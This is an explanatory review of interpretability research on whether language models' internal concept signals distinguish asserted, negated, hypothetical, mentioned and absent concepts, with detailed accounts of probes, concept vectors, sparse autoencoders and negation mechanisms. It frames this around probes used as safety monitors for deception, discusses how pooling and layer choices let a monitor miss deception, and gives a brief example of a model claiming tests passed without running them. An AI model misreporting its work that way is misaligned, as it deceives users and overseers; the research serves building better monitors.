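# Do language models represent a concept differently when it is present, mentioned, negated or absent?

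## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept as present, mentioned, negated or absent?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next. As it processes a text, it computes numbers called activations, and simple tools called probes can often detect from these whether the text involves a concept such as fear, ambition or deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as diagnostics for locating information in a frozen model and later became live safety monitors, including monitors for deceptive intent. But a text can report a deception, deny one, imagine one, or just contain the word. How informative a high reading for "deception" is depends on whether, and how, the activations differ between these cases.

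Seven sentences and one piece of behaviour, all built around the same concept, cover most of what researchers have tested:

- "She deceived him." The concept is asserted: the text puts it forward as true that a deception took place.
- "She did not deceive him." The concept is negated: the text puts it forward as true that no deception took place.
- "She failed to deceive him." This too is a negation, as far as the outcome goes, although the word "not" never appears. It also suggests that she tried.
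- "If she had deceived him, he would have left." The concept is hypothetical. The speaker considers a deception without claiming one.
- "He wrote the word 'deceive'." This is mere mention: the word or topic occurs, with no claim that anyone deceived anyone.
- "Do not mention deception." The concept is prohibited. An instruction rules it out of the conversation and leaves open whether anyone has deceived anyone.
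- "She painted the fence." The concept is absent.
- A model tells its user that all the tests passed, having never run them. The concept is enacted: it describes what the model itself is doing. The words on the screen look as innocent as the sentence about the fence.

The word "status" will stand for this whole family of relations between a text, or a model, and a concept.

Medical text processing has used a similar scheme for years, because a hospital note names many illnesses that the patient does not have. *BRIDGE* (2025) includes a 2010 task that assigns each medical problem in a record one of six labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or belonging to someone other than the patient. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) gives "Her mother has breast cancer" as an example of the last label. The boundaries between labels are partly a matter of convention. *Beyond Negation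 Detection* labels the general statement "Adults above 70 are at greater risk of cancer" as hypothetical, while *BRIDGE* reserves that label for problems that this patient may develop.

*ClinicalBench* (2026) examined mentions of medical concepts and found that 618 of them, or 15.7 percent, did not state that the patient has the condition: 442 denied it, 94 called it possible, 71 placed it in the past, and 11 were conditional or hypothetical. A system that treats every mention as a present condition can therefore get at most 84.3 percent of the mentions right, even if it recognises every condition.

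### Use, mention and assertion

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. In the standard examples, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the name refers to a person in "Jim went to Paris" and to a word in "'Jim' has three letters". Writers usually signal the difference with quotation marks, or sometimes italics, but speech has no clear counterpart to quotation marks. A phrase can also be used and mentioned at once. In "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", the quoted words help to report what Quine claimed and also show that he used those words. Attempts to define the distinction more exactly run into disputes about what quotation is.

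Philosophers count "He wrote the word 'deceive'" as a mention but "Do not mention deception" as a use, because "deception" there refers to deception itself. As the term applies to monitors, mere mention is a wider category that also includes "The seminar covers deception", which uses the word in its ordinary sense but doesn't say that anyone deceived anyone. Experiments on quoted words therefore test something different from experiments on topics, and a model could treat one of these like an assertion and not the other. As of April 2026, *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) still listed among the open research questions whether the difference between use and mention can be traced to a model's internal representations at all.

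The other relevant distinction is between a content and its assertion. A thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it, which Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named the Frege point after the logician Gottlob Frege. The clause "she deceived him" has the same content on its own and after "if", but it isn't asserted after "if". If the content changed, the inference "if she deceived him, he will leave; she deceived him; so he will leave" would be invalid, because "she deceived him" would mean something different in each premise.

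Negation works differently, because someone who says "she did not deceive him" is still making a full assertion, with a negative content. That content can also occur unasserted, as in "if she did not deceive him, who did?". Geach concluded that treating negation as the opposite of assertion is a mistake. For a model, this means that a concept can have more than one status at once. A single internal scale from "asserted" to "negated" could not represent a concept that is both negated and hypothetical.

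Ordinary language also lacks any expression that regularly marks assertion. Even "it is true that" can appear inside an "if" clause, where what follows it is not asserted. Readers mostly infer assertion from the fact that a clause stands alone, but they may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who utters a line of verse merely for its poetic quality. A clause can also be asserted without standing alone. In a question adapted from Geach, "Is he aware of the fact that she deceived him?", the speaker asserts that she deceived him. One might therefore expect a model to have recognisable internal marks for "not" and "if" but none for "asserted", which would be the default. It also follows that searching a test sentence for a list of words like "not" and "if" is not a reliable way to assign its status.

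### Where a reading comes from

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Llama-3-8B, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 320 places to take a reading, one per token at each layer, and phrases like "the model's deception signal" leave out which of them researchers used.

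In models of this kind, the activation at a given token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. All the operators in the sentences above come before the word "deceive", but in "She deceived him, or so he wrongly believed" the correction comes after "deceived", so it cannot affect the activation there in any layer.

### Three instruments and one intervention

The simplest instrument is a concept vector. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives the usual recipe in a set of instructions for an AI agent. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, records one activation per sentence, and subtracts the average for one side from the average for the other:

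v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Here h₊ stands for the activations on sentences with the concept and h₋ for those on sentences without it. The score of a new activation h is its dot product with v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The sign of the score shows which side h leans towards, and its size shows how strongly. Many researchers instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only the angle between them matters.

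A negative score means that the activation resembles whatever the researcher put on the minus side. If that side held sentences about fences, a negative score on the deception vector suggests something like fences, not a denial of deception.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a variant of this recipe to build vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion. The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each of these averages to remove whatever emotional stories have in common. They also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

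A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the common logistic form:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weights w serve as the concept vector, b shifts the threshold, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones.

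Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained such probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and counted a concept as present when the output was above 0.5. For each concept, they used a language model to write thousands of paired examples from shared sentence templates. In one pair for ambition, the speaker in the positive example aims for a million followers, while the speaker in the other only needs the followers to see something. The probes did well at every layer except the first, where the final token's vector does not yet contain any context and accuracy was close to chance. But the researchers designed the examples to have the concept either present or absent, whereas "I have no wish for a million followers" negates it. An output below 0.5 on that sentence would not show whether the model represents ambition as negated or as absent.

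The third instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, slightly simplified, the reconstruction is

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + b

Each d is one direction in the dictionary, each z is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant vector. Training forces nearly all the z's to zero, so that a handful of directions, called features, account for any one activation. Researchers don't choose the concepts beforehand. People or other models label the features after training by looking at the texts that activate them. Abdelwahab and colleagues consider this a drawback of SAEs, because someone who wants to monitor deception cannot specify a feature for it in advance. It is also a possible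 advantage for the present question, because the researcher's own idea of the contrast does not influence the directions, although it does influence the labels. A feature labelled "deception" from its strongest examples may respond to the word, the topic or the act.

All three instruments are passive. *Don't Ask* (2026) restates a well-known limitation of probes: high accuracy does not show that the model uses the direction that the probe has found. Steering tests this. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations in the middle of a run,

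h′ = h + αv

and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Sofroniew and colleagues did both for preferences. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. The reading of the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity correlated with that activity's rating at 0.71, and for "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. They then added the vectors to those same words. "Blissful" raised the ratings by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303, so the vectors have some influence on the choice and do more than accompany it.

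Steering alone does not show which status a vector represents, though. If adding a deception vector makes a model write about liars, the vector may well represent deception only as a topic. Lying to the user would be much better evidence that the vector is related to enacted deception. The interpretation therefore depends on which change in the output the experimenter counts as a success.

### Three candidate pictures

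A concept's signal could relate to status in at least three ways. The signal might track only the topic, rising whenever the text discusses deception, with nothing in the same activations to distinguish the cases. It might track the topic while other directions encode the status. Or it might track asserted presence, rising only when the text presents a deception as real.

| Case | Topic only | Topic, with status stored elsewhere | Asserted presence |
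|---|---|---|---|
| She deceived him | High | High, no special mark | High |
| She did not deceive him | High | High, plus a mark for "not" | Low |
| She failed to deceive him | High | High, plus a mark that it did not happen | Low for a deception, high for an attempt |
| If she had deceived him | High | High, plus a mark for "if" | Low |
| He wrote the word "deceive" | High | High, plus a mark for quotation | Low |
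| Do not mention deception | High | High, plus a mark for prohibition | Low |
| She painted the fence | Low | Low | Low |
| The model deceives its user | Low, unless the model computes with the concept while deceiving | The same, plus a mark that it concerns the model | Low if the signal follows what the text claims, high if it follows what the model does |

The last row matters most for safety, and the three pictures predict least about it because they describe how a model handles text it reads. Whether a model that is deceiving someone also activates its concept of deception is a separate empirical question.

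The topic-only picture is hard to maintain as a claim about a whole model if the model handles negation competently. Nguyen and colleagues report that the six models they studied preserved negation almost perfectly when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A model cannot do that unless its activations somewhere distinguish "she deceived him" from "she did not deceive him". *Don't Ask* cites a related point from information theory, that a representation cannot hold more information about a task than the input does, so the useful question is how easily one can extract it. The topic-only picture could still hold for a monitor, which consists of a particular instrument applied at a particular layer and token.

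The other two pictures are harder to tell apart than they look in the table, because the choice of training examples can make one look like the other. Suppose the simplest form of the second picture is true. After we subtract what all sentences share, the activation for "she deceived him" is a topic direction T, and the activation for "she did not deceive him" is T + N, where N represents the negation. The activation for "she painted the fence" is zero, and for "she did not paint the fence" it is N. Let T and N be perpendicular, each with length 1.

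A researcher who subtracts "she painted the fence" from "she deceived him" gets the vector T. Both deception sentences score 1 on it and both fence sentences score 0, so the researcher may conclude that the model represents only the topic. Another researcher subtracts "she did not deceive him" from "she deceived him" and gets −N. This vector separates affirmed from negated sentences perfectly, but "she deceived him" and "she painted the fence" both score 0. A third researcher trains a probe with "she deceived him" as the positive example and the other three sentences as negatives. The weights T − N solve the task, giving 1 to "she deceived him", 0 to "she did not deceive him", 0 to "she painted the fence" and −1 to "she did not paint the fence". With a threshold of one half, this probe responds only to asserted deception. That looks like proof of the third picture, even though the model stores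 topic and status separately.

Such a probe would be useful, but it can miss a concept when the sentence negates something else, and its test scores would not reveal this. "She did not paint the fence, but she deceived him" contains both T and N. If a monitor adds up the scores across the whole sentence, the total falls back to 0 and it misses the deception, unless the activations also bind the "not" to the fence.

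Published methods use different contrasts to build a concept vector. The pairs in *Retrieval is Enough* differ in the word that carries the concept, while those of Nguyen and colleagues differ only in whether a negation is present. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* adds hard negatives, which are examples close to the concept in meaning that are not instances of it. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about how a model represents a concept and each be correct about the vector it built.

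### Layer, token and pooling

The strength of a fixed concept vector can depend on which layer is measured. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two prompts in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The prompts differed only in the dose, which was 1,000 milligrams in one and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. At the digit that differs, the "terrified" vector showed no systematic difference in early layers but was stronger for the dangerous dose in late layers. They interpret this as early layers encoding the local meaning of words and later layers combining it with the context. They found a similar shift with negation. At the emotion word itself, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar values in early layers, but the value for the negated version dropped to near zero by the late layers. A researcher who measured only early layers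 would therefore have concluded that the vector tracks the emotion as a topic, rather than whether the text asserts that the emotion is present, as the late layers indicate.

A concept may be represented strongly in the middle layers and fade before the output, or it may persist through the last layer. Readings from the last layer alone cannot show which happened. This is a reason to take readings at every layer, as *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* does.

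The choice of token matters just as much. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tracked the cosine similarity between activations and concept probes along an encoded chain of reasoning. In the intermediate layers, the similarity peaked where the text was discussing the concept. Nguyen and colleagues recorded activations at the first token of the negated verb and at the final token of the sentence, usually the full stop. The verb's token is the natural place to look for the verb's own meaning. The activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, but it may carry only what the model needs for what comes next.

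Most monitors have to reduce the readings from many tokens to one number, and the method they use can change the conclusion. If a 20-token text has a reading of 10 at "deceive" and 0 everywhere else, the maximum is 10, the average is 0.5 and the last token gives 0. In "she did not deceive him", a model's signal might start high at the verb and be gone by the full stop. The maximum would then support the view that the vector tracks deception as a topic, while the last token would support the view that it tracks whether deception is asserted to be present, even though both readings come from the same run and the same vector.

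*ActivationReasoning* (2025) uses both a score for each token and an aggregate over the text (the mean, by default), on the grounds that single words may signal a concept only weakly while a longer stretch is more robust. That is plausible for a theme that runs through a passage, but less so for a brief event. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their probes on stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appears in just two. At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe, reading only the latest token, rose above 0.5 when ambitious words appeared and fell again afterwards. They also defined a version that averages over everything read so far, in which the two relevant sentences make up about a sixteenth of the average by the end of the story.

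In a conversation, representations at different token positions can also reflect different speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the one in the model's reply. They compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.11), and the reading at the colon was the better predictor of the reply's emotional content (0.87, against 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message). If deception behaves like emotion in this respect, a user's talk of deception and a model's preparation to deceive would show up at different tokens, and a monitor that averages over the whole conversation would mix them.

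## What happens to a concept's signal when a sentence negates it?

The first tests of negation in language models measured only outputs. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on sentences like "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", comparing the probabilities of the completions "bird" and "tree". Both versions of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones. The larger version's five likeliest words after "A robin is not a" were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly.

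People rarely have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree, though. Ettinger also tried a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". On the negated ones, the smaller BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one 87.5 percent of the time and the larger BERT did so 100 percent of the time, perhaps because statements like these are more common in the training text. The robin sentences came from a 1983 study that had found a similar insensitivity to negation in people. Their electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after "bird" was typical of an expected ending, even when the sentence included "not". People can still tell that "A robin is not a bird" is false, so an early measurement can miss negation that a system handles later.

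The original test also had only 18 pairs of sentences. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) introduced two sets of more than 700 pairs and measured how often adding "not" changed a model's top prediction. For the larger BERT, the prediction changed in 33 percent of the old pairs, and in 40 and 54 percent of the pairs in the two new sets. For GPT-3, it changed in every pair in all three sets. A changed prediction can still be false, so these figures show only that "not" affected the output.

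Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, that separates positive words from negative ones. In 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", they measured where the negated word fell along this direction. "Fail" and "doubt" started on the negative side in the first layers. By layer 10, between 78 and 100 percent of the negated words had switched sides, depending on the method used to find the direction.

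They also traced part of the mechanism. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word in "I would not hesitate", but not in "I would always hesitate". A neuron two layers later is active on "hesitate" only when a negation comes before it. So even a small model from 2019 had components that connect a "not" to the word it negates.

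### The negation test on emotion vectors

Sentiment is a single scale from bad to good. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a similar test on many separate concepts. The researchers built the vectors from stories that covered the same 100 topics for every emotion, so a difference in subject matter can't explain a difference between two vectors. They also removed directions found in emotionally neutral text, which mostly made the readings less noisy. The main findings held without this step.

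In the negation test described earlier, a user either is or is not feeling a given emotion. At the emotion word, negation changed the reading only in later layers, where the reading for "not feeling" dropped to near zero.

The negation took effect at different layers for other tokens, so there is no single layer at which the model "resolves" it. At the word "now", which ended the user's statement, the two versions already differed in early layers. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, early layers had no emotional content, and both the emotion and the effect of the negation appeared only in later layers. The negation may show up early at "now" because that word has no emotional meaning of its own, so any emotion found there has come from earlier words and may already reflect the "not". At the emotion word, the word's own meaning is present from the start and has to be removed.

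The sentiment reading switched sides while the emotion reading only fell to near zero, probably in part because of how the researchers built the directions. The sentiment direction has "good" at the opposite end from "bad", and never failing is good. An emotion vector has one emotion at one end and no particular emotion at the other. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for opposite emotions, such as joy and sadness, point in partly opposite directions. If the model had turned "not happy" into "sad" at that token, the reading on the "happy" vector should have gone below zero. Because it stayed near zero, it seems more likely that the model removed the emotion than that it replaced it with its opposite, at least on average over the emotions they tested.

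It also means that the late-layer reading for a denied emotion is about the same as for a sentence unrelated to emotions. With only this vector, one could tell "afraid" from "not afraid" in late layers, but could not tell "not afraid" from "painted the fence". The reading does not show whether the model represents the denial in some other direction.

The drop might occur because the model represents the denied emotion as absent, or because a denied emotion is usually irrelevant to what comes next. The second explanation fits Sofroniew and colleagues' description of the vectors as tracking whichever emotion matters for the current phrase and the text about to follow. The two explanations make different predictions for a sentence like "I'm not angry, but you'll regret this". If relevance explains the drop, the "angry" reading should stay high despite the "not".

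### Is it the words or the sentence?

Emotion vectors may respond mostly to vocabulary, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. It used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, and averaged them over each story. The stories came from a replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' method, including its rule that the writer must not name the emotion. These averages were enough to identify the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. A story about a desperate man can leave out the word "desperate" and still be full of words that tend to appear near it. So being able to read a story's emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model understands the story.

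The negation result is harder to explain this way. Suppose that in "I am feeling afraid now" only the word "afraid" contributes to the "afraid" reading, and that it contributes 1. The average over five words is 0.2. Adding "not" makes six words and lowers the average to 0.17, which is nowhere near zero. "Not" could have a negative contribution of its own, but a fixed contribution can't do this job for every emotion. Each emotion vector is a difference from the overall mean:

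vᵢ = mᵢ − m̄, so v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₇₁ = 0

If n is a fixed vector for "not", its dot products with the 171 emotion vectors must also add up to zero, so adding n can only lower the readings for some emotions by raising the readings for others. The model needs a computation that depends on the word after "not" to bring both the fear reading in "not afraid" and the calm reading in "not calm" to zero.

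Prompts that differ in only a few words provide further evidence. In the Tylenol prompts described earlier, the rise in the "terrified" reading for the dangerous dose was largest at the colon before the reply. The reading seems to reflect the danger of the situation. It can't reflect the feeling the user expressed, because the user says that they feel great and that all their pain is gone. *World Properties without World Models* concedes that averaged word vectors can't be used to test scenarios like this one, and lists such scenarios among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

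In another prompt, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions then continue with the same text, which says the couple is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow with their closest friends and live music. At "hard" and "good", the "happy" reading differed most in the early layers. Over the shared text about the party, the early layers showed almost no difference because the words are the same, but the late layers did. Their difference peaked at the word "throwing", continued at a low level through the rest of the party description, and was very pronounced at the colon before the reply. So late layers can carry meaning forward from a previous sentence, which is a longer distance than between "not" and "afraid" in "not feeling afraid".

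These experiments looked closely at only a few prompts in one model, and other models may distribute the processing across their layers differently. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) built emotion vectors in two smaller open models. Gemma-4-E4B already represented in its early layers whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, while Apertus-8B built this up gradually through its late layers. Reading the late layers on the assumption that the model has already processed negation may therefore not work in every model.

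Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B using 205,200 newly generated stories. The emotions were arranged in much the same broad pattern as in Claude. Much of that pattern was already present in the model's input vectors, before any layer had combined a word with its context, which supports the sceptic's point about vocabulary. Hollowell left out the tests that involve an assistant's replies, so the replication doesn't show whether the negation result holds in Gemma.

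Hollowell's results complicate a negation test in two ways. First, in ordinary text, at least 52 percent of the vectors responded most strongly to tokens that don't express any concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the strongest response fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. A test that measures a vector only at the emotion word may therefore miss the places where the vector is most active. Second, some vectors, such as "desperate" and "surprised", responded to negative contractions themselves, so a "not" can raise the reading on a vector unrelated to the word it negates.

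### How "not gas" becomes "solid"

Emotion vectors show that the signal changes, but they don't show how the model changes it or what the model represents instead. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) addresses this by tracing the effect of negation from the word "not" to the model's answer.

To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model can add up independent clues, because "Colosseum" suggests Italy and "country" suggests the names of countries. Adding up clues doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because "amphibian" suggests frogs and "not" on its own doesn't suggest any particular animal. The model has to combine the two words, and Zhou and colleagues consider two ways it might do so. In suppression, the model first promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of the amphibians. In construction, it builds a new representation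 of "not an amphibian", which directly promotes suitable answers such as mammals.

Their dataset has 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions with four phrasings each. The prompts in a pair differ only in the negation. For example, one pair consists of "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where a correct answer is "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where a correct answer is "dog". They measured behaviour in six open models with around 7 billion parameters and studied the mechanism in two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The layer numbers below are for Llama, which has 32 layers.

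When a prompt asks for something that is not a gas at room temperature, attention first carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word, "gas". The researchers tested this by trying to tell the negated prompt from the affirmative one using only the activation at that position. By layer 4, they could do so almost perfectly.

Near-perfect decoding at such an early layer might only mean that the model has copied a tag that marks an earlier "not". It doesn't show that the model has worked out what "not gas" means, or that it uses the tag. So the next step was to interfere with the model and see what stopped working.

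An attention head can move information only from the tokens it attends to. The researchers restricted the final token of the prompt to attending to itself and to the first token of the text, which is an empty marker. This stops the final token from receiving information from the rest of the prompt at the chosen layers, but doesn't remove information it already holds. The intervention is fairly mild because these two tokens already receive, on average, between 64 and 80 percent of the final token's attention. Doing this in a window of layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on the negated prompts. A second method pointed to the same region by replacing the attention output at these layers with the output from the affirmative prompt.

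The researchers examined the output of the attention near layer 14 with the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into scores for words, as if it came from the final layer. For "not gas", the attention output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". None of these words appears in the prompt, which is what construction predicts.

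Across the whole dataset, they took the ten most strongly promoted tokens at each layer from 10 to 18 and had a language model judge whether any of them related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept. The model judged that at least one did for more than 80 percent of the prompts. They repeated the procedure with the most strongly demoted tokens and found words related to Y itself for more than 30 percent of the prompts. For example, when Y was "Europe", the attention output demoted "Europeans" and "european". Both counts peaked at layer 14.

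Finally, the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, turn this into an answer. Using sparse autoencoders, Zhou and colleagues found a feature in layer 22 that promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic" on the "not gas" prompt. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". There is less evidence for this step than for the others, as Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind for eight.

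Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more. The evidence that models use both is good, but comparing 80 with 30 percent is an unreliable way to measure their relative importance. A prompt counted if even one related token appeared in any of nine layers. Many more words fit "not Y" than fit Y, so a match is easier to find for construction. The judge may also have accepted weak matches. Its instructions were to ignore speculative connections, but they included a worked example in which "Remaining" counted as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to something that doesn't decompose.

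*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also found that attention heads in the middle of the model matter, specifically those in layers 4 to 6 of the 12 in GPT-2 Small. Their role is less clear, because disabling them weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own template sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside set of 360 pairs.

If construction is common, concept vectors can activate on text that never mentions their concept. A text that says "not gas" can activate "solid" without mentioning solids. Similarly, "she was not honest" might activate a deception vector although no word in it refers to deceiving, and that activation would be correct. It's less obvious what a model could construct for "she did not deceive him", because a person might do many things instead of deceiving someone, while there are so few states of matter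 that excluding one nearly gives the answer. Zhou and colleagues' prompts all name a category and ask for an example, which may make construction look more common than it is in ordinary prose. They also studied only explicit negation such as "not", and left out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

### Late attention that restores the wrong answer

The models answered the negated questions poorly despite this machinery. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model scored it higher than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The six models got 92 to 97 percent on the affirmative prompts and 45 to 58 percent on the negated ones. A typical mistake was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

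The cause was attention in later layers. Around layer 17 of Llama, some heads, which the researchers call shortcut heads, associate the negated concept with its usual examples and promote those examples despite the "not". When the researchers used the same method as before to cut off the final token's attention from some middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models.

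| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The last column slightly overstates the improvement, because it gives the result for whichever starting layer worked best in each model. Even then, about a third of the answers are wrong, so shortcut heads in late layers can't explain all the errors. But removing information made every model better at answering the questions, which is striking because it normally makes a model worse.

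Guessing would also produce an accuracy near 50 percent, but the training history of OLMo-2, whose developers have released versions from many stages of training, suggests that the models weren't just guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts plunged early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't explain the early drop, whereas the whole pattern would appear if the model learned to infer "frog" from "amphibian" before it learned what to do with "not".

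### Suppressed retrieval and a favourite alternative

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale but explain it differently. They assembled 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, including questions about facts, fictional worlds and images. Each pair has an ordinary question, like "What is the capital of Spain?", and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They tested eight models and considered only pairs in which the model answered the ordinary question correctly. In 37 to 71 percent of these cases, the model gave the same answer to the negated question, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

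The two commercial models in the test also repeated their answers, Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent. Larger models seem to do this less often, since the rate fell from 61 percent in the smallest of three Gemma 3 models to 37 percent in the largest.

Some of these repetitions may occur because the model treats the "not" as a slip and answers the question the user probably meant. A model might reasonably do this with a question as strange as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but a clear, grammatical question can still be one that nobody would ask. BERT's much better results on natural sentences are a reason to consider this explanation. The task is also harder than translation. The models that translated negated sentences almost perfectly in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments only had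 to preserve the negation, while here a model has to come up with a different answer.

Two patterns in the errors are harder to explain by odd wording. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when the question was negated if they had been more confident of it, although knowing the answer well should make it easier to exclude. They also tended to give the same answers to different negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a country's capital would usually be right for Spain but wrong for France.

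To explain these patterns, Yoon and colleagues examined cases in which the model did give a suitable alternative, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The effect of "not" reaches the final token mostly through the words that specify what kind of answer is wanted, such as "the capital of". It reaches those words in layers 8 to 11 and passes from them to the final token in layers 22 to 25. The resulting change in the final token's activation is similar across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change. Subtracting that mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. So at this stage the model seems to have a general push away from the usual answer, but no specific replacement for "Madrid" yet.

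Later components produce the replacement. The attention heads that normally retrieve the answer by attending to "Spain" attend to it less under negation. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. A small set of MLP neurons then promotes particular candidates, such as "Paris". These neurons promote similar candidates within a category even when the original answer is different, so they don't seem to depend on what the question excludes.

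### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both teams find that a model weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative, with important steps in the middle layers. They also agree that this process occurs in many of the cases where the final answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the alternative "solid" as expressing a representation of "not gas" that the model has put together from its parts. Yoon and colleagues think "Paris" is a default from the right category, which the model would have promoted whichever city the question excluded. The logit lens can't easily distinguish these interpretations, because a default that happens to be correct looks the same as a constructed answer. For example, "America" could be what the model computes from "not in Asia", or it could be the first place the model promotes whenever the answer should be a place.

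The difference may come partly from the questions. Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a favourite answer will nearly always be correct. An answer to "not an amphibian", such as "dog", must avoid a whole group. A good test would keep the category fixed and change the excluded group, asking for an animal that is not an amphibian, then not a mammal, then not a bird. If the model constructs its answers, the promoted words should change each time to avoid the excluded group. If it relies on favourites, "dog" should keep appearing even for "not a mammal".

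The explanations of failure also differ. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to shortcut heads that override a correct result. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the correction itself, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude. Their evidence is a comparison of successes and failures. In successful cases, one important head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3 to 8.6 percent. When the model repeated its answer, the same head reduced its attention only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could easily have both a strong association with the original answer and a weak correction, and either would produce the same error.

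### Why a wrong answer doesn't show that the model missed the "not"

A model's output depends on which token gets the highest score, or logit. Negation can change the scores a great deal without changing which one is highest. Suppose that after "An animal that can fly is a", the logit is 12 for "bird" and 6 for "dog". "Bird" is then e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as "dog". If the logits after "An animal that cannot fly is a" are 9 and 8, the output is still "bird", but "bird" is now only e¹, or less than 3, times as probable as "dog".

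Zhou and colleagues checked whether negating a prompt moved the gap between the two answers in the right direction, by any amount. It did in 95 to 98 percent of prompt pairs, although the same models answered only about half of the negated prompts correctly. This test is lenient, since a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, but shifts unrelated to the meaning would go the right way only about half the time.

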